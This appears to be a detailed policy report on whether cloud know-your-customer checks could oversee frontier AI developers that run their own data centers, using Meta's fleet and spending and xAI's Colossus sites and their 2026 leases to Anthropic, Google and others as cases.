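# Meta and xAI as frontier AI developers without a public cloud business: what oversight remains

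## Why cloud customer checks do not reach a developer that runs its own data centers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They include Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Training these models takes a great deal of compute, the processing power supplied by specialized chips in data centers. Many developers rent compute, as OpenAI has from Microsoft and Anthropic has from Amazon and Google. Meta and xAI trained frontier models in data centers that they ran for their own use, and until 2026 neither had a business renting that capacity to others.

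One influential approach to overseeing AI relies on the companies that rent out chips, known as compute providers. A provider already knows whom it bills and how many machines each customer uses, and it can cut a customer off. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to check their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded this duty into a general scheme of oversight. Both papers treat a developer that rents compute as the ordinary case. Meta and xAI became the standard exceptions because they run their own data centers. Both have since moved toward selling compute, but checks on their customers would not cover their own AI development.

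### From chips to a training run

Training repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model's output fits its training data. The work is mostly multiplication and addition, and one such operation on a chip is called a FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A single chip would take far too long to train a frontier model, so developers use a fast network to join many chips into a cluster that works on one run.

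A worked example shows how the size of a fleet limits what a developer can train on it. Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, each with a top speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the cluster reaches 40% of its top speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. The total is then:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

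For comparison, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. On the assumptions above, about 32,000 chips would cross that threshold in ninety days. Heim and colleagues estimate about 60,000 H100s, because they assume 34% utilization and, it appears, a lower speed per chip. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, yet the estimates differ by almost a factor of two, so anyone who estimates the size of a training run from a chip count should expect an error about that large.

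The result is also an upper limit on the size of a training run. Heim and colleagues describe a "compute budget" that the developer can use for one big run, several small ones, or answering users' questions with models it has already trained. Egan and Heim add that, with experiments and refinements, a project can use two to four times as much compute as the actual training. In that case, the fleet in the example could support a final run of roughly 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The limit also rises with time, since the same chips do twice as much work in 180 days as in 90. An outsider who knows the size of a fleet therefore knows what the developer could train by a certain date, but not what it is training or whether it has started.

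### Identify, record, report, refuse

Banks have to establish who their customers are before moving large sums for them, a duty known as "know your customer" or KYC. Egan and Heim applied the idea to compute. They argued, in part, that renting out chips leaves more control in place than selling them, because a provider can measure rented access and end it at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported chip or see how it is being used. They also expected most developers to keep renting, because AI requires so much compute that building and maintaining their own data centers is impractical for most of them.

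Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total FLOP, which they suggested setting near the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023. Few customers would ever reach that threshold, and those that did would be verified in four steps.

The provider first collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, directors and ultimate owners, checks these against government registries, and asks in general terms what the compute is for. It then keeps a running total of the customer's use. It can do this without opening the customer's files because providers bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into FLOP by the same kind of multiplication as above. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider has to report some customers to the government, such as those on export control lists, those whose funding has no clear source,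 and those that ask for significantly more compute than leading models usually take. A customer that crosses the threshold without completing the check loses access, and the government could direct a provider to pause or end service to anyone who violates the scheme.

Heim and colleagues go further and propose that cloud providers oversee what customers do as well as check who they are. Providers would keep records, secure models against theft, verify what developers tell the government, and enforce rules by denying access to computing power. For example, a provider might withhold a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government of a planned training run.

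Providers can do part of this verification with data they already have. They can usually see how many chips a job uses, how much power those chips draw and how much data passes between them, and a large training run tends to leave a recognizable pattern. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers mostly generated the test jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data center, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. A provider currently cannot establish what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data.

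A developer could also evade customer checks by spreading a training run over several providers, much as bank customers learned to split large cash transactions into pieces under the $10,000 reporting line. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, and both papers want providers to share information with one another.

### American rules for rented compute

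The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a check of this kind in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). The proposal rests on two presidential orders, one from 2021 about foreign hackers who use rented American servers and the 2023 order on AI. It concerns "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented machines on which customers run software they choose.

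Each American provider would have to write and maintain a customer identification program. The provider would collect every prospective customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet address, and verify the identity of foreign customers and of foreign individuals who control a customer or own at least 25% of it. If verification failed, the provider would follow set procedures for refusing to open the account, watching it more closely or closing it. It would keep records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Providers would also report to the department any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with capabilities that could assist cyberattacks. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties. The bureau estimated that the rule would directly affect at least 25 providers, and possibly many more resellers.

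American customers would face much lighter checks. The provider would collect their details, largely to establish that they are American, but would not have to verify their identity unless a foreign owner joined the account or a foreign person bought part of it. Providers would have to report only foreign persons' training runs. So the department would have learned nothing from the rule about a model that Meta or xAI trained, even if either company had rented every chip from Amazon. Heim and colleagues noticed this gap at the time and recommended that providers also check domestic frontier developers. They added that this would probably need new legislation, since the emergency powers behind the proposal cover dealings with foreigners.

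The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a review of the department's regulatory agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), does not name the proposal among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. The review covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission is weak evidence.

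Later measures also focused on foreign users. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regulation, and the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no American export control would then restrict the supply of cloud computing. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). In November 2026 the bureau issued an interim final rule, which Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, described as a bar on using remote data centers to get around limits on hardware exports. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*,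 says the rule targets Chinese companies that remotely use advanced chips whose sale to China the US restricts. None of these measures addresses an American developer training on its own machines in the United States.

### Public cloud, wholesale lease and in-house use

How much a customer check can add depends on how the developer gets its compute. Public clouds rent machines to the general public, usually through self-service accounts and sometimes by the second. An identity check adds the most for small customers, about whom the provider may know little more than an email address and a card number.

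A wholesale lease is a negotiated contract that gives one named customer a large block of computing power for months or years. Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which already looks into the customer to make sure it can pay. The Bureau of Industry and Security included "dedicated" machines, which serve a single customer, in its 2024 definition, so such a lease would probably count as long as the provider runs the hardware. Since the customer's identity is rarely in doubt, the value of the check lies in the provider's record of use and its ability to stop service.

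In-house use means that a developer controls the chips, whether it owns or leases them, and uses them for its own models. Customer verification does not reach this use because no outside company operates the machines. The 2024 proposal covers products "offered to a consumer" and describes the typical customer as someone who contracts with a third party for access to hardware. A company that trains on its own cluster does not offer that computing power to a consumer and has no such contract.

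A company can rent some of its compute, run the rest itself, and lease spare machines to others, all at the same time. The provider it rents from sees only the rented part. Leasing machines to others makes the company a provider too, so it may have to give the government information about its customers, but its own training remains as private as before.

### When developer and operator are one company

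Both founding papers address this case. Egan and Heim define a compute provider broadly enough that it could include in-house capacity, and they write that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor and record their own use. They leave the details to further research and expect that the president would have to grant additional authority. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape the scheme by labeling its use internal. They prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud" partly because it includes companies that mainly supply themselves, and they give Meta as an example.

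A wider definition does not supply the missing third party. Governments depend on what AI companies report about themselves. Heim and colleagues doubt that these reports are always reliable, so they turn to providers. A company that keeps records on its own training and forwards them to a regulator is still reporting on itself.

For Meta and xAI, the lack of an independent identity check is the least serious loss, because regulators can identify both companies without a cloud provider. It would matter more for a little-known company that quietly assembled a large cluster.

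The loss of an outside record of use matters more. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud customers find it very hard or impossible to alter the technical data behind a provider's bills, such as the type of machine and the hours of use. A developer that runs its own data centers has the same data, but it runs the meters and keeps the logs itself, and outsiders have no customer invoices to compare them with.

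Nobody outside the company can cut off service, either. A cloud provider can revoke a customer's access from its own control system without the customer's consent. To stop a run on an in-house cluster, a government has to order the developer to stop it and rely on the developer to comply, or find a way to act on the building, the power supply or the company's finances.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer and a provider within one firm, or in a close partnership, have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress. Their remedies include more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, operating licenses and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. They also suggest government spot checks and a registry of chip sales to keep providers honest. These measures let the state inspect an operator directly, and most would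 work just as well if the operator had no customers.

The exception also matters less given the warning about partnerships, because a developer that rents computing power may still have a provider with a stake in its success. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, for example, and Amazon in Anthropic. No American rule yet requires providers to verify domestic developers, so the checks that would not cover Meta and xAI are, for now, mostly a proposal.

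### Judging the alternatives

An oversight lever is any legal, commercial or physical way for an outsider to learn about a developer's work or restrain it. Customer verification is one, and a pollution permit or a loan contract may be another.

Does the lever identify the developer, even one that wants to stay unknown? Does it show the size of the fleet, which limits what the developer could train? Does it reveal a training run before the run ends? An annual report could easily miss the ninety-day run in the worked example. Does the lever allow anyone to stop the run, and if so, who would have to act?

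Finally, it matters whether a rule has been enforced. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

When a developer rents compute, customer verification of the kind Heim and colleagues describe could identify the company, measure the part of its compute that the provider supplies, warn of a large run and offer a way to halt it, though it has no record of use against an American developer. It does none of this for data centers that Meta or xAI runs for its own models. There, what outsiders can learn or prevent depends on the developer's lenders, chip suppliers, permit offices and regulators.

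## Meta: a large in-house fleet, rented capacity and a planned cloud business

Meta ran large data centers for Facebook and Instagram long before it trained frontier models, and it is still building more. Since 2025 it has also become a very large customer of cloud companies, and in 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began talking openly about selling computing power to others. Because Meta rents some of its compute, customer verification would cover that part. How much outsiders could learn about Meta's models this way would depend on which workloads Meta runs on rented capacity and which it runs in its own data centers.

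### The fleet behind Llama and Muse

Meta was unusually open about its early clusters. In March 2024 it described two, each with 24,576 H100s, which it was using for Llama 3, a family of models that anyone could download. Meta released the largest Llama 3 model that July and reported that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about 69 days, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

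The largest Llama 3 run used those 16,000 chips, less than 5% of the roughly 350,000 H100s that Zuckerberg had said in January 2024 Meta would have by the end of the year. Meta also needed chips to rank posts and advertisements, answer users and run experiments. Anyone who assumed that the whole fleet would train one model would have overestimated the size of the run about twentyfold.

Zuckerberg said in October 2024 that Meta was using a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s for Llama 4. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it said it was training on 32,000 chips. Developers received the released models poorly, and within months Zuckerberg had moved the company's AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

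In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced two far larger sites. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, was to reach one gigawatt of electric power in 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, could grow to five gigawatts over several years. Meta is developing it through a joint venture with outside investors. A year later *Meta Compute*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026), put the capacity under construction at Meta's two largest campuses at 2.5 gigawatts. It also describes "tents", a lighter type of data center. Meta can finish these much faster than conventional buildings, so outsiders get less warning of new capacity.

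A site's power capacity gives a rough limit on the compute available for a training run. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, the network and the cooling, so one gigawatt would supply about 700,000 of them. They could perform roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days at 40% of top speed. That is more than fifty times the compute used for the largest Llama 3 run and about twenty times the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which would raise the figure, but a single run might not keep so many chips busy, and Meta needs part of any large site for other work.

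The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. On its second-quarter earnings call on July 29, Meta (2026) presented Muse Spark and its successor, version 1.1, as early steps in training progressively larger models. Muse Wonder followed in October, and Meta (2026) called it "our first frontier model" in its third-quarter results. Larger models are already in development, according to a translation of the October earnings call published by the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney in *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

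Meta had published the chip count and total FLOP for Llama 3. On the July call, Zuckerberg gave neither figure for the models then in training and did not name the data center where Meta was training them. No rule required the earlier disclosures, which came with research papers and models that Meta gave away.

### What the spending figures show

Meta does have to tell its investors what it spends. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets, which at Meta now means mainly servers, data centers and network equipment. Meta's capex was about $72 billion in 2025. Meta (2026) reported $31.1 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and expected between $130 billion and $145 billion for the year. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that third-quarter capex was $34.9 billion and that Meta had raised the lower end of its forecast to $135 billion.

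Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months. To reach its forecast, it would have to spend between $49 billion and $59 billion in the last quarter, at least 40% more than in the third.

Meta no longer covers this spending from its current income. Its third-quarter capital spending exceeded the $32.8 billion in cash that its operations generated (Riley, 2026, *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*). Its long-term debt had already risen from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion in June. In July, Meta announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas.

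Meta had given no capex figure for 2027 by the July call. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that planning remained "highly dynamic" and that Meta wanted as much capacity as it could get in both 2026 and 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 2027 capex to be "shockingly high". Gerut's report on the October results includes an analyst's forecast of $1.2 trillion for 2027, but this covers technology infrastructure as a whole.

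Capex is a poor measure of what Meta can train. It combines spending on buildings that last decades and chips that Meta replaces after a few years, and it leaves out fees to cloud companies, which count as running costs. Its timing can also mislead. Li said that for 2028 and beyond Meta is securing land and power now and will decide about chips later, so an outsider could see a huge site years ahead without knowing how many chips it will contain.

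### Meta as a cloud customer

Meta (2025) told investors in October 2025 that it needed more computing capacity than it had expected, and that it would both build its own and contract with cloud providers. News reports in August had already put a six-year contract with Google at more than $10 billion. In September CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed a contract with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion through 2031. Nebius, a similar company based in Amsterdam, announced one in November worth about $3 billion over five years. Both companies signed larger deals with Meta in the spring of 2026, worth up to $27 billion for Nebius and about $21 billion for CoreWeave. In June 2026 Meta contracted for about 1.6 gigawatts from Crusoe, which builds data centers and rents out computing power. That is more than the one gigawatt Meta had planned for Prometheus in 2026.

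Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Meta contracted for more than five gigawatts of outside capacity in the first half of 2026, and nearly ten gigawatts since early 2024. They also estimate that outside companies now supply most of the capacity Meta adds. The estimates come from their firm's own model of the industry. They cover contracted capacity, much of which may not be running yet.

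On both the July and October earnings calls, Li named payments to outside cloud companies among the reasons for Meta's higher infrastructure costs. According to Eastmoney's translation, she listed them last of three reasons in July and first in October. Companies often list such reasons in order of size, so cloud payments may have become the main cause of the increase by October.

The five gigawatts combine two kinds of contract with different implications for oversight. In a cloud contract, the provider owns or controls the chips and operates them for Meta. In a colocation contract, a landlord supplies a building with power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own machines. The landlord knows who the tenant is and how much electricity it uses, but it does not operate the chips and has no record of chip-hours. The customer checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 cover companies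 that supply processing power or similar resources, so they would probably not apply to a colocation landlord. The free part of SemiAnalysis's analysis does not give the split between the two, but the capacity that cloud providers could observe under these contracts is less than five gigawatts.

### What the providers could learn

If the United States had adopted the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed and extended it to American customers, Google, CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe would each confirm that their customer was Meta, which is already public knowledge. Each would also keep a running total of Meta's use.

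Those totals would soon stop being informative. Contracts worth billions of dollars buy far more than the roughly 32,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. Meta would be above the threshold at every major provider more or less permanently, whether it used the chips to train a new model or to answer questions with an old one. The scheme works better for smaller customers, whose use is usually low and then rises sharply.

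A provider could look for the pattern of a large training run, as Heim and colleagues suggest. But Meta also trains large models to choose posts and advertisements. In July Li described a new advertising system built on the same kind of model as a chatbot, and said that Meta had begun to train a large model on data from its recommendation systems. Without access to the code and data, a provider that correctly detected a large run might struggle to tell whether it was training one of these models or the next Muse model.

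Meta may choose to keep its largest training runs on its own sites. A frontier run needs many chips on one fast network, and at its own site Meta can design the network around the run and decide which work has priority. It also avoids placing an unreleased model on another company's machines. By contrast, Meta can easily divide the work of answering users among many sites and providers. One gigawatt at Prometheus would be enough, without rented chips, for a run far above any compute threshold that governments have used.

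This is an inference from how training works, and some evidence goes against it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that most of Meta's new capacity comes from outside companies and that most of it goes to Meta Superintelligence Labs. If both estimates are right, the lab must get at least some of its new machines or buildings from outside companies. The lab's outside capacity could be entirely colocation, where Meta still runs the chips. It could also include large rented clusters, in which case a cloud provider might see an important training run from start to finish.

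On the July call, an analyst from JP Morgan asked why Meta was buying compute while it considered selling some, and whether the difference lay in training versus inference (running a finished model). Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and did not say which work ran on the rented machines. An overseer with complete records from every provider would know how much compute Meta rented, but would still need Meta's own figures to know whether its largest run used that compute.

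### From buyer to possible seller

On May 27, 2026, Zuckerberg said that a cloud business was "definitely on the table". Bloomberg reported on July 1 that Meta was planning one, and shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell as investors wondered whether Meta had built too much. The next day, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues rejected the idea that Meta had overbuilt. They expected it to keep adding capacity and to lease out a little because the price it could charge had become so attractive.

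The price came from SpaceX, which had begun leasing out part of xAI's fleet that spring. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google bring in three and four times as much per megawatt as other providers charge. They calculate that one gigawatt leased on these terms would earn about $50 billion a year. They predicted that Meta would soon sign a similar contract, most likely with Anthropic.

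Within about two weeks, outlets reported that Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic. Constantin's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) both covered the talks on July 17. The details appear to come from a single New York Times report, which other outlets repeated with small differences. The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026) describes preliminary discussions about a two-year agreement with monthly payments, worth more than $10 billion, while Milwaukee Sun's *Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic* gives the value as up to $10 billion.

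Either way, the lease would be small next to Meta's fleet. Ten billion dollars over two years is $5 billion a year, which would buy about 100 megawatts at the SpaceX price that SemiAnalysis calculated, or 300 to 400 megawatts at a third or a quarter of that price. Anthropic would therefore get the equivalent of 2% to 8% of the capacity Meta contracted for in the first half of 2026 alone. Even 100 megawatts would be a large block for one customer. By the same conversion as before, it could supply about 70,000 H100s, enough for a run of roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days.

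Meta did not confirm the talks on its July 29 call, but Zuckerberg listed "potentially selling compute directly" among the services Meta might offer to businesses. He said Meta was getting many offers at well above what it had paid. Li said selling some compute could help pay for construction while Meta kept the ability to use the capacity itself when needed. Both also stressed that Meta was short of compute. When an analyst asked whether Meta planned to use everything it built through 2027, Li replied that Meta was limited by supply and that even the core business had profitable uses for more compute.

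In September Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, which carries out tasks such as shopping and adds to demand for the same chips. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in about six weeks, Riley reported, but Meta had not launched the service worldwide because it takes so much computing power. Zuckerberg expected it to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That could free capacity for a lease, or Meta could use the savings to offer the agent in more countries.

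In his prepared remarks on the October 21 call, as abridged and translated by Eastmoney, Zuckerberg focused on selling use of Meta's models. He described training as a large fixed cost and said that a company with a leading model should sell as much high-margin use of it as possible. Meta had set up a business platform to do this, whose offerings included access to Muse Wonder and a coding product. In the translated remarks, he does not mention leasing out chips.

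As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a signed lease with Anthropic or anyone else. Meta may have signed one privately, since companies do not always announce such deals at once. On the available evidence, Meta buys large amounts of compute but has only considered selling it.

### Selling a model and selling compute

Only some of Meta's business services would make it a compute provider, though news coverage often treats them as one cloud plan. Meta already sells access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its output. Meta chooses the model and runs it on chips it controls. The customer pays for the output and cannot use the chips to train another model.

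A customer that leases raw compute decides what to run on it, which could be a frontier training run. The 2024 proposal was about rentals of this kind, so under such a rule Meta could sell Muse Wonder to any number of large companies without taking on a provider's duties. But a single lease of the kind Meta reportedly discussed with Anthropic would probably bring it under the definition of a provider.

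Some arrangements are harder to classify. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Meta was in final talks in July to run private copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, at first for its own staff and perhaps later for customers. Amazon already offers Claude to its cloud customers in a comparable way. If Meta did this on its own chips, Claude would be running in Meta's data centers, but Anthropic would not be renting machines there for training. Meta's customers would be buying model output, as they do with Muse. This would look more like model access than a compute lease, although the press could describe either as a deal between Meta and Anthropic.

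Meta also has a financial reason to prefer selling model access to selling raw compute. Zuckerberg said in July that he expected "significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly", and that it would be foolish to sell all the compute for a quick profit. If he is right, most of the business Meta builds around its fleet will stay outside customer verification, and selling raw compute will remain a sideline for times when prices are high.

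A government would learn little even from a signed lease. Meta's own training would stay as private as before, and the 2024 proposal would not require a report on Anthropic's training because Anthropic is an American company. The lease could also end early. SemiAnalysis describes a SpaceX contract that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and thinks the same option would appeal to Meta because it could then return the chips to its own lab.

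## xAI: how Colossus went from private training site to leased capacity

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, began as an ordinary cloud customer. In 2024 it moved its training to Colossus, its own data center in Memphis, Tennessee. By 2026 its new parent, SpaceX, had leased out more than half of the chips at Colossus and a second site nearby, mostly to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX already sells compute on a very large scale, while Meta has only considered doing so. SpaceX's leases therefore show what could be learned from customer verification when a frontier developer becomes a compute provider.

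### From rented machines to Colossus

In July 2024 Musk said that xAI had trained Grok 2 on 24,000 H100s contracted from Oracle, an American cloud company. Running at 40% of their top speed for ninety days, those chips could perform about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the 2023 reporting threshold of 10^26 but above most outside estimates for GPT-4, so Oracle would probably have had to verify xAI under Egan and Heim's scheme.

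Musk announced at the same time that xAI would build its next cluster itself, after news outlets had reported that it was negotiating a much larger rental from Oracle. He said xAI could catch up only by being faster than every other AI company, so it had to control the construction. The decision also meant that no outside provider would have a record of how xAI trained its next models, though Musk did not mention oversight.

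xAI put the cluster in a disused Electrolux factory. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the first part came online in 122 days. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. Satellite images broadly support the claim. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a research group's record of the site, dates the first visible work to April 24, 2024, and the full 100,000 H100s to September 2, which is 131 days later.

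Epoch AI measures sites in H100 equivalents, which count each chip by how much computing it can do compared with an H100. Its estimates for Colossus 1, and those in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) for the second site, show how fast the fleet grew:

| Date | Site | H100 equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
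| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| August 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Early 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW |

According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 was the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024 and again in February 2025. Its first 100,000 H100s are the fleet in the worked example at the start, so from late 2024 xAI could have completed a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, at Colossus. For Grok 4, released that July, xAI said it used its 200,000-chip cluster for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

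Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Its figure for Colossus 1 fell to 209,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025, after xAI had removed some of the chillers, and returned to 276,000 by November, though the chips may have stayed in the building throughout. Satellite images also cannot show whether the chips were running.

### Colossus 2 and the merger with SpaceX

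Colossus 2 consists of data centers in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed gas turbines to power the site quickly. Its first cluster came online in 91 days, according to SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed it second in November 2026, behind a site that Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. SpaceX wrote in June that it was training Grok-5 at Colossus 2.

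SpaceX's capacity figures are hard to match with outside estimates. In June the company put the two sites together at about 1.0 gigawatt of compute power. By September 30 it was reporting 1.7 gigawatts of "nameplate" capacity, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites add up to about 1.3 gigawatts. SpaceX's September figure is almost a third higher, even though Colossus is one of the most closely watched AI sites in the world. Nameplate capacity usually means what equipment could do at its full rating, so SpaceX may be counting machines that it has not yet switched on.

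Two mergers changed formal control of the fleet, although Musk controlled xAI, X and SpaceX throughout. In March 2025 xAI bought X (formerly Twitter), whose public posts it uses to train Grok. SpaceX then acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, and the unit now operates as SpaceXAI.

The SpaceX merger made xAI's finances much more visible. xAI had been a private company, but SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 and had to describe its business to investors. Its prospectus lists the AI business's capital spending ($12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026), the power capacity of Colossus and the main terms of its contract with Anthropic. An overseer could learn more from the prospectus than from any customer check then in force, but SpaceX wrote it to sell shares and did not have to disclose the size or date of any training run.

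### The leases

SpaceX's first outside customer that spring was Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with compute and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares.

The contract with Anthropic was much larger. Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would use all of Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips. SpaceX's prospectus later showed that the deal also included Colossus 2 and covered about 325,000 chips in total, which implies roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2. Anthropic pays a lower fee for May and June 2026, then $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

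On June 5 SpaceX disclosed a similar contract with Google for about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month. The Next Web valued the full contract at roughly $30 billion. Reflection AI, an American startup that plans to release its models for anyone to download, followed with a smaller contract for machines at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*.

| Customer | Chips | Monthly fee | Full fee payable | Either side may leave |
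|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | July 2026 to May 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after December 31, 2026 |
| Reflection AI | GB300s, a newer Nvidia design | $150 million | July 2026 to the end of 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |

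Google pays about $8,400 a month for each chip and Anthropic about $3,800. The difference probably reflects the age of the hardware, since two-thirds of Anthropic's chips are at Colossus 1. At these prices, Reflection's fee would pay for between 18,000 and 39,000 chips. The lower figure is more likely because Reflection's chips are new.

The notice periods make the long terms less firm than they look. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the value of the Anthropic contract if it runs for three years. In the version of the prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted on May 20, either party could end the contract at any time on 90 days' notice. The June 1 version added the initial three-month period, so the firm commitment is about six months. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, contrasts the multi-year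 income in the filing with Musk's talk of a six-month lease that SpaceX might take back, but both descriptions fit the terms. By December 2026 the initial period had passed for both Anthropic and Reflection, so either customer or SpaceX could end their contract by the following March.

Google also negotiated a delivery deadline. If SpaceX had not supplied the full capacity by September 30, Google could have left after a one-month grace period or kept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee, according to Particle News. There appears to be no direct public confirmation that SpaceX met the deadline, but indirect evidence suggests that it did, or came close. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reported on November 28 that Google already pays $920 million a month. That is the full fee, which Google would not have owed for a partial delivery, though Kowalski may have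 taken the figure from the contract. Musk also said in late November that Google wanted more capacity (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI*, 2026). Google would have had little reason to ask for more if SpaceX had badly missed the first delivery.

No other large tenant appears to have signed publicly by early December. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a July Wall Street Journal report of talks to supply the Pentagon with data center capacity potentially worth billions of dollars, but that deal was not final. SpaceX told investors that it expected to sign more such contracts and would sell compute to "a limited number" of customers. It has not described anything like a public cloud with self-service accounts.

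### Why SpaceX gave up the chips

Musk said xAI leased out Colossus 1 because it had already moved its training to Colossus 2. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that the night before the deal was announced, xAI told customers it would shut down several older Grok models in about two weeks. He wondered whether xAI had been running those models at Colossus 1 and had to clear the site for its new tenant.

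Colossus 1's mix of chips may also have made it the easier site to give up. Epoch AI estimates that it contains H100s, H200s and B200s, which differ in speed and memory. During a large training run, the chips repeatedly stop to combine their results, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones unless engineers divide the work unevenly. The mix matters less for answering users, because each copy of a model needs relatively few chips and can run on a single type. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI says has only B200s and the newer B300s, is better suited to one very large run.

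Money was also a strong reason to lease out capacity. In 2025 the AI business lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Grok had lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in revenue and capability. A Moody's analyst told him that SpaceX could charge a premium because customers needed computing power immediately and a large data center can take years to build.

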